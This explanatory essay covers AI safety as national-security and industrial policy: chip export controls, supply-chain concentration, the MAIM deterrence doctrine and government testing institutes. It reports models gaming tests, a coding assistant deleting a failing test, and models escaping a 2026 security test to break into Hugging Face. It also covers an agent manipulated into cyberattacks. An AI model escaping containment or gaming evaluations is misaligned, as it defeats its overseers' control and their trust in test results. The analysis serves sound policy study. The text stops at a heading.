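# AI safety and verification standards as national-security and industrial policy

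## What does it mean to make AI safety a security or industrial matter?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It began as a research field, but governments now do a growing part of the work, mostly with tools they already had. These include national-security tools such as classified testing, export controls and powers to exclude a supplier, and industrial-policy tools such as chip subsidies, data-centre permits and technical standards. Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Four months later, the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office that runs a test usually decides who learns the result, and its legal powers determine what can happen to a model that fails, though a change of name alone is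 little evidence that either has changed.

### Alignment, evaluation and verification

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. Its weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the research by more than 100 experts, treats alignment as a propensity, something a system tends to do with the capabilities it has. The report adds that the intentions may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole, so a government that demands an aligned model must specify whose intentions count.

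A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. For example, it may test whether a model can write working attack code, whether it misleads its user when telling the truth would make it fail the task, or whether a persistent user can talk it past its refusals. A good score is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A safety standard is a written, testable requirement for how developers build, test or secure AI, and it may be voluntary or binding. Deciding whether an evaluation result is good enough requires such a standard.

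Verification means checking a claim independently, and what the claim is about matters a great deal. For example, if a developer claims that its model refuses to help a novice grow a dangerous virus, an outside team can verify the model's behaviour by sending it such requests and checking whether it refuses.

The developer may also claim that it runs such tests before every release and keeps its model weights secure. Questioning the model can't confirm these claims, so an auditor has to read records and inspect systems to verify the developer's compliance, often with the company's own promises. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and most such commitments remain voluntary.

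A claim may also concern hardware. For example, an exporter might state that a thousand AI chips went to a data centre in Malaysia and serve customers there. An inspector can count the chips, and engineers have proposed technical ways to check that a chip is at the location stated on its export licence (location verification). Neither method shows who logs in from abroad, so the chips' use needs a separate check. Verifying the hardware also doesn't show that the software is safe, since a data centre at the licensed location can still run an unsafe model.

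### One test in three offices

National security is the protection of a state and its people against hostile states, armed groups and other grave threats. Political scientists call it securitisation when politicians present an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional powers. Industrial policy is state action to build up chosen domestic industries through subsidies, procurement, permits, tariffs or standards. Technology sovereignty is a state's ability to use and govern a technology without another state being able to cut off its access. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) treats this ability as a matter of degree, spread across data, compute (the processing power that AI runs on), models and norms.

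A hypothetical example shows why the choice matters. A developer is about to release a new model, and evaluators run one test of whether it can guide a person with no laboratory training through growing a dangerous pathogen. The model gives useful help in 12 of 100 attempts. The three offices in this example are simplified types, because their actual powers differ from country to country.

A product regulator, like those that license medicines, would compare the figure with a published standard. The developer would see the full result, and the public would probably see a summary. If the standard allows at most five successes, the regulator can refuse approval. The developer can challenge the refusal in court, where both sides would argue over the same standard.

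If a security agency runs the test, the questions become secret, because a good set of questions about pathogens also shows a reader what to study. Ministers and intelligence staff see the results, and an allied government may see them too. The developer may get a briefing, but outside scientists get nothing. The agency may have no formal power over releases, but it can make requests, and a company that wants government contracts or export licences has reason to listen. An informal request leaves the developer with no formal decision to appeal. Where the agency can issue an order, a court may have to hear the evidence in closed session.

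For an industry ministry, the test would be a condition in a grant agreement or purchase contract. The developer and the officials who manage the money would see the score. The officials could not stop the release, but they could withhold the next payment, a permit or a share of publicly funded computing power. The developer could challenge that decision through a contract claim or an administrative review. The ministry also wants the company to succeed, so it has a motive to interpret a score of 12 out of 100 leniently. A security agency has a motive to interpret it harshly, because few people will blame the agency for a product that never launched.

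Real policies mix these aims. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) presents a scoring tool for AI bills that treats "safety and security", national security and industrial policy as separate goals, alongside civil rights and antitrust. One bill can score on several of them. The tool measures emphasis, and the paper does not claim that it measures whether a policy works. Separating the goals is still useful, because a law whose title promises both safety and support for domestic industry can do a lot for industry and very little for safety.

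### Where AI chips come from

Much of the state's practical leverage over AI comes from chips, because so few firms can make the best ones. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) follows an AI accelerator, the specialised chip that trains and runs models, through its production. Nvidia, an American company, controls the architecture and the software around it. Engineers lay out the circuits with specialised design programs. TSMC, in Taiwan, may fabricate the processor, printing the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. A packaging step joins the parts, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai assemble the servers. The servers go into data centres, and most users rent time on them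 from a cloud company.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each step is, with the index that antitrust authorities use. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of all market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the share of supplier i. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American agencies call a market highly concentrated when its score exceeds 1,800. A supplier with 90% of a market contributes 8,100 points on its own.

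| Step | Who supplies it | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | One firm, about 86% | not available |
| Chip-design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms, the largest about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
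| Cloud infrastructure | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 |

These are market figures for 2025, which Akimitsu compiled in a single-author preprint in July 2026, and several rest on commercial estimates that shift from quarter to quarter. The fabrication figure needs more caution than the others because it comes from a 2021 source and cannot reflect factories that have opened since. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors for AI chips at around 90%, which also suggests that production is concentrated. Its commentary says that monitoring chip production for verification looks feasible because there are so few factories to watch, although China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

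Data centres are a different sort of bottleneck because the scarce resource is electricity and permission to use it, which no single company controls. Akimitsu notes that a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

Akimitsu argues that a concentrated supplier should concern a security ministry rather than a competition authority because losing an input can do far more damage than a rise in its price. A price rise affects a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so a 1% rise in the price of an input that makes up a fifth of the cost adds only about 0.2%. Gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, is such a small share that even doubling its price would barely change the product's cost. But a factory that needs gallium and cannot get it has to stop production. China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium,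 put the metal under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024.

No country controls the whole AI supply chain. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that American design and cloud firms depend on Asian fabrication, memory and assembly, while the fabricators depend on foreign machines and materials. Each state can harm the others at some step in the chain but would be harmed by retaliation at another.

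### How export controls work

An export control is a legal requirement to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system that covers AI chips. An exporter must establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Each listed item has a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The number and the destination together show whether the exporter needs a licence.

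The rules apply by ownership as well as location, because a Chinese company could otherwise easily avoid them by opening an office in a third country. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the chip controls in force until November 2026 required licences for about 40 countries and for any company, anywhere in the world, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, in another country under an American arms embargo, or in Macau.

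A Chinese firm could still rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre without owning or importing any. BIS closed part of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated purpose was to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round the existing limits (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to such companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

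National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the licence requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad when the data centre changes how it uses them. BIS can also create a duty case by case, by informing a company that particular items carry an unacceptable risk of diversion. Because the duty depends heavily on what the exporter knew, exporters have to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers.

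The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave certain model weights their own export classification number, 4E091. The government never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the number, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records. American export policy on AI now applies mainly to chips, the means of making them, and the computing power they provide.

If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign person in its own building, the law also deems this an export to that person's country. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* describes the obligation to obtain a licence first, and names universities and high-technology research institutions among the typical applicants. The regulation, reproduced in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. The threshold for a "release"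 is low. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from an American national laboratory, lists reading a specification, conversation and hands-on training as examples.

Boston College's *Key Definitions* excludes citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum from its definition of foreign persons. A Chinese-born engineer at an American chip designer may therefore read controlled drawings with a green card, but may need a licence to read them if on a work visa. Fundamental research, which BIS defines as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, is exempt. Published work on AI safety can therefore circulate freely, but a company's unpublished technique may not be exempt.

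### Safety risks and security risks

Writers on AI define "safety" and "security" differently. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish them by intent, using safety for unintended harm and security for harm that an adversary tries to cause. Their example is a message sent with a checksum, a short number computed from the text that lets the receiver detect accidental errors. An eavesdropper can rewrite the message and attach a new checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Bengio and colleagues instead call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or malicious misuse, and use security to mean resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks. A fraudster using a chatbot to write scam emails is therefore a safety problem under their definition, but usually a security problem under Lin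 and colleagues' definition.

The most workable way to decide which part of the state should act is to treat misuse, theft and foreign dependence as security risks, and accidents and loss of control as safety risks. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Foreign dependence differs from the other risks because even a model that behaves perfectly is a security risk to a country if another government can switch it off.

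Misuse has the most extensive public record. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on OECD incident records up to August 2026, finds many cases, rapid growth and strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud. But incident counts partly reflect what people notice and report, and Bengio and colleagues warn that systematic data on the frequency and severity of harms remain limited for most risks.

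Safety and security risks can make each other worse. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring, so a security failure becomes a safety failure. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) therefore treats security as a frequent precondition for safety. In the other direction, a model that follows any instruction it reads is badly aligned, and an attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in a web page or an email.

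Cases in which the model itself is the adversary are the hardest to classify. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) sets out an agenda based on the views of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, who placed the study of AI systems attacking their host computers among the ten most cost-effective tasks. Some of its authors disclose that they work for firms selling this kind of security service, so the ranking deserves somewhat less weight, though the problem does not depend on it. A model that recognises a test and behaves well only while it lasts is more like an attacker than a random fault. Containing such a model takes access controls and monitoring, which are ordinary work for a security team, but the fault comes from how the developer trained it.

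## Should alignment failures count as threats to national security?

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something that its developers and users did not intend. Most are minor, such as a coding assistant deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. The dispute over national security concerns the few that could do serious damage, and it is largely about who takes charge of preventing them. If a government treats these failures as security threats, intelligence services, defence ministries and export-control officials get a say, and they bring secrecy and emergency powers. Otherwise the problem stays with civilian regulators, courts and the companies.

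### The case for the security label

The argument has three premises:

1. A misaligned model can cause harm on a national scale.
2. Its developer does not bear the full cost of that harm, so the developer will spend too little on preventing it.
3. Only states have the intelligence and the powers needed to detect such a system and stop it.

Much of the reasoning comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) name rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as the three threats that AI poses to national security. They describe several ways people could lose control of AI. An economy or an army could come to depend on it so heavily that nobody can switch it off, or one person could release a capable agent without safeguards. They worry most about automated AI research. They imagine an AI that does research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000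 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and they think people would probably lose control of the process.

That is a judgement based on how unreliable present safeguards are. The authors admit that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages on a large scale without risking the disaster itself, so the evidence has to come from smaller failures.

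There were some alignment failures in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken out of a security test. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) examines the episode in detail. The models were running with reduced safeguards in an environment the company believed was isolated. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. In August, Meta said that its AI had also hacked another company.

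Many newspapers wrote that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski think this framing is unhelpful because it shifts responsibility away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models followed instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and the operators did not reliably enforce any limits. If that is right, the July incident was a containment failure, and the remedy is better-run laboratories.

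The two readings are more compatible than they look. Woodward and Rogoyski also write that a system of this kind will take any route to its objective, including ones its operator would never have approved, which is close to the definition of an alignment failure. A well-aligned model would have stayed within the test even though it was able to leave. The operators' mistakes let an alignment failure reach an outside company, and fixing either the mistakes or the misalignment would probably have prevented the intrusion.

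None of this caused harm on a national scale. Deliberate misuse provides better evidence on scale. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking roughly thirty organisations, and that the agent had done an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded. The agent was doing what its user asked, so this was not an alignment failure in the ordinary sense, but a misaligned agent would have the same skills. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. The first premise is therefore well supported for harm to single organisations, but harm to a whole country is still a forecast.

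The premise about costs is easier to accept. Another company's experiment led to an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that delays a release for safety work bears the full cost of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone. Governments can also be tempted to put speed ahead of safety. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI because losing to a rival seems worse.

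If a company doesn't pay for the harm it causes, that is a reason for some kind of public control, but it doesn't show that the control should be a security matter. When a factory pollutes a river, legislators can make the polluter liable, require insurance or demand a licence, without involving the intelligence services. The threat of damages does little to deter a firm when the harm would be so large that the firm would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. Even then, the usual answer is to require permission in advance, as civilian regulators do for nuclear power stations and medicines.

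The claim that only states can do the job is partly true. Only a state can negotiate with a foreign government or hold classified knowledge of weapons to test a model against. States can also act fast, as in June 2026, when an American export directive led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. But state intelligence about AI has been patchy. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) recounts that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself disclosed what its models had done. A civilian regulator with a legal right to inspect the company's records could check such an account without intelligence powers. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that any organisation can practise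 containment on its own systems, even if it does not own a frontier model.

The premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than is usually drawn from them. Security agencies have a strong case for treating foreign AI projects and tests that involve weapons as their responsibility, but a much weaker case for treating every alignment failure inside a domestic laboratory that way.

### Deterrence by sabotage

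*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, shows how far the security argument can go. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI when the paper came out. Leicht points out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that Scale AI had recently won a defence contract.

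"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects three other strategies. It argues that lifting all restrictions would let terrorists obtain dangerous capabilities. A voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and no side could verify that the other had stopped. Satellites could detect a secret American project to build superintelligence first, and China would not wait for it to succeed. The paper instead proposes deterrence between great powers, controls that keep AI chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and investment at home, including in chip factories.

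*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the deterrence part of its strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose country A races towards superintelligence. Its rival, country B, is in danger whether or not A keeps control of the system. If A loses control, the system threatens everyone, and if A keeps control, A can dominate B. So B has a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A can foresee this and expects to lose its investment, so it holds back. B holds back from its own project for the same reason.

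Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the relationship between the United States and China, because data centres are easy to attack and hard to protect. Burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

Sabotage would escalate in stages. A government would start by spying on a rival's laboratories and could then secretly interfere with training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Next, it could physically attack the same sites, although the authors think this is probably unnecessary, and then threaten targets unrelated to AI.

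To maintain the arrangement, each government should make clear in advance which steps it might take, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. Large data centres should be far from cities. Rivals should agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They should also accept inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary chatbots. The authors do not want the standoff to last for decades, and they hope that the threat of sabotage will give both sides a reason to be more open with each other.

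The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on timing. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, which is hard to miss, but MAIM requires a government to recognise a dangerous project while there is still time to stop it. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to see, but they are an imperfect guide to a project's progress. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek relied on better algorithms to build R1 with much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies can report it, or from one of many scattered laboratories. Spying on a rival's progress also looks very much like stealing its secrets to catch up.

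Misjudging a rival's AI projects would be dangerous in either direction. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project and attack. Or they might do nothing because they missed a superintelligence project with a new design that needs few chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar argument about the balance of power in general: governments can count planes and missiles, but AI capability is hard to measure, so two sides could each go into a war expecting to win it.

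*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) partly answers this by arguing that governments can improve both their view of rival projects and their ability to sabotage them, and that stability needs enough of each. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better surveillance and cyber defence by the targets may make covert sabotage infeasible. That would leave only physical attack, and a peace that depends on each side's willingness to bomb the other's data centres would be very unstable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that all of this assumes there is some level of AI progress that a rival can detect and interrupt before anyone builds a system smarter than humans. Wildeford doubts the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

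In defense of the deterrence doctrine, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, so its rivals have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone likes the doctrine. That is plausible, but an incentive to act doesn't enable a government to tell when it should.

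MAIM also has little to do with most alignment failures, because it is meant to stop a government from taking a deliberate gamble. The agents that reached Hugging Face came out of a company's security test, and no foreign power had a reason or the time to intervene. Deterrence might slow a race, but someone would still have to use the extra time to make models do what their developers intend.

### What the label does to politics

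Critics of the security framing worry less about whether the danger is real than about what governments do once they have called it a security threat. They start from securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In this theory, securitisation takes two steps. A person with authority declares that something threatens the survival of something valued (the "referent object"), and the audience accepts the claim. The size of the danger doesn't determine whether this happens. Traffic fumes kill far more people in most countries than terrorists do, but governments have suspended ordinary legal protections in response to terrorism, not fumes.

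The effect of treating AI as a security threat depends heavily on whether the threat is said to be to the nation or to humanity. The political scientist Nathan Sears compared claims made on behalf of each. His abstracts, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, describe three cases: attempts at international control of atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He found that whether states acted to protect humanity depended mainly on rivalry or agreement among the great powers. When claims about the nation prevail, states fear each other more than the shared danger. On this view, calling alignment a matter of *national* security encourages each government to build faster, which makes the alignment problem worse.

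Three cases can't establish much about cause and effect. Countries that already distrust each other will both talk about national security and fail to cooperate, so the talk may be a symptom of that distrust. Sears partly allows for this by including the distribution of power among his explanatory factors. The biological weapons case is also mixed evidence, because Cold War rivals did conclude that treaty. A national-security ministry can recognise a danger it shares with its enemies, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that one state's loss of control would endanger all the others. The humanity-wide alternative has also been criticised. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a policy in humanity's name would safeguard people or simply extend power across the globe.

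Within about a week of the publication of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Leicht objected that commentators were treating a security takeover of AI as inevitable when it wasn't. American defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the military budget. When President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on computing power for OpenAI, he presented it almost entirely in civilian terms.

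Several groups gain from predicting a national-security takeover. Large developers can use government ties to shut out new competitors, and defence technology firms want the contracts. Safety advocates have noticed that Republicans who dislike regulating commercial products may accept rules for a strategic asset. When others adjust to the takeover they expect, they help bring it about. Leicht joked that it was time to rename the US safety institute. Britain had just renamed its own, and the United States soon did the same.

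His reasons for caution are practical. Officials can dismiss outside experts for not having seen the secret evidence, and can remove decisions from public debate. The change is hard to reverse once agencies have budgets and companies have contracts. It could also increase the risk of conflict, damage a commercial sector that has served the United States well, and turn a business race into a military one.

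Leicht conceded that an external shock could bring the security services in, and that some level of capability would make government intervention close to necessary. Laboratory agents have since broken into other companies, which looks like such a shock. A prediction can also help make itself true and still recommend the right policy. But the June 2026 directive supports his warning about abrupt and unaccountable power. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without notice and had no contractual remedy. Legislators could put expiry dates on emergency powers, which would reduce some of the irreversibility he fears but would not address the lack of contractual remedies or the knowledge that only insiders hold.

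People can also use national security to argue for less safety oversight. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. One of his examples is a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed as part of a bill in May 2025 but which never became law. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without the ban.

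Abiri argues that this belief holds only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down, and racing without safeguards makes a country safer overall. He denies all three. Against the first, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

More recent evidence is less favourable to him, at least for hacking. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Woodward and Rogoyski, who report the test, call the gap real but narrowing. So a lead can persist in the field that security ministries watch most closely, although the test doesn't show that deregulation produced it. Abiri's case that rules don't slow innovation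 also relies heavily on studies of environmental regulation, which may not carry over to frontier AI. His argument about the third assumption is stronger, because a model released without testing can help a country's enemies as easily as its friends.

Abiri criticises the security framing when it leaves out the alignment problem. He accepts that AI poses real security challenges, and he wants stronger rules because of them. Hendrycks and colleagues also attack the hands-off strategy on national-security grounds. If a minister sincerely counts alignment failures as threats, cutting safety tests to save time weakens security. But a politician can talk about a race and ignore the reason for caution, and Abiri's examples suggest that this happens often.

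The remaining objection comes from military engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (AI Now Institute, 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that arms-race thinking is weakening assurance for military AI. Assurance is evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In established practice, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then show that the system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and a far lower target for designers. The strictest grade of safety equipment may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

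AI laboratories mostly test general models on general tasks and choose their own limits. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this unfavourably with aviation, where inspectors certify a specific design against specific requirements. They cite the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate models like those behind chatbots for defence use. Instead, it adopted the laboratories' style of capability testing and ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation. Company secrecy hides how developers built the model, and military classification hides how soldiers use it. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to treating alignment as safety, because a targeting system could do exactly what its makers intended and still be dangerous where an army uses it.

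By the critics' own account, Starr developed his methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry doesn't have to produce loose standards. Their criticism applies to governments that base acceptable risk on urgency or let the vendor decide it. A defence ministry could avoid that by setting a risk limit for each use before it buys anything, and by letting people outside the programme check the evidence. The critics' point about alignment is also correct, but a system that departs from its makers' intentions is hard to certify for any use.

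### A model of the race

Most of these objections reflect a worry that rivalry makes people careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses that worry as a small mathematical model, which makes it easier to see which parts of the problem a security framing would change.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model describes them with five quantities:

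- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do.

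Take the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5 in the two-team race, both teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

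The result changes when every team can see every other team's capability, because the leader then only has to worry about the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, it can choose a safety level of 0.6 without being overtaken. To overtake, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety level to just under 0.3, which gives it a payoff of about 0.3. Letting the leader win also gives it 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to try. A leader with a thin margin has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

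The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Ignorance is always safest, which surprised the authors. Openness between rivals is safer than private knowledge in the second row but riskier in the third. The percentages are only illustrations, since the authors did not fit the model to any data. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, that the first AI decides everything and that every team dislikes every other team equally.

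A security framing mostly affects enmity (e). A company that loses to a competitor loses money, but a government that has told its citizens that a rival's victory would mean subjugation has pushed e close to 1. It could even push e above 1, where people would prefer a disaster to an enemy's success. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" as an example of this preference. Armstrong and colleagues left that case out of their model.

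A government could reduce the number of teams by merging its domestic laboratories into one project, which lowers the risk in most versions of the model. But the merger might also alarm the rival and raise enmity. Security agencies also affect what each side knows about the other's capability, because secrecy hides it and spying reveals it. MAIM depends on rivals being able to see each other's work, and the table suggests that this openness is more likely to help once hostility has fallen. The model doesn't include sabotage, which would make winning less valuable if rivals could reliably stop the leader, but could increase the danger if they couldn't.

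The most useful change would be to stop teams from choosing their own level of safety. In the model, each team cuts precautions because it expects the others to do so. A government can set a binding minimum for every laboratory in its territory without calling the matter national security. It can't bind foreign laboratories without an agreement, which diplomats and security officials would have to negotiate.

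Rendall and colleagues, arguing from international relations, reach a similar recommendation. They take the danger of losing control as seriously as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but they want the United States to work on safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. In their view, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States still has a good deal of influence over how hostile the contest becomes. It would waste that influence if it counted alignment failures as security threats but also treated every Chinese advance as one.

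## What has government testing of AI for security risks achieved?

Testing is the mildest security tool that governments apply to AI. By early 2024 Britain's institute, AISI, had begun testing models before their release, and that April it agreed to run joint tests with its American counterpart. By the end of the year the two had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to AISI's list of publications. The tests have since produced some of the best public measurements of how well AI can hack, and they have led to some fixes in released products. There is little public evidence that a result from either institute has kept a model off the market.

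### New names and new missions

When the British institute changed its name in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office. Alignment and loss of control stayed within its remit. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects in a £27 million alignment research programme, and in April it published tests of whether models would sabotage safety research.

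The American change went further. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced CAISI in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also gained industrial-policy duties: to assess foreign AI systems and their adoption, follow international competition, and help guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

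CAISI has been an unstable place to work. According to a November 2026 Associated Press report, carried in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre hired and fired a director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now also its acting director. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It also has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

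### How a pre-release test works

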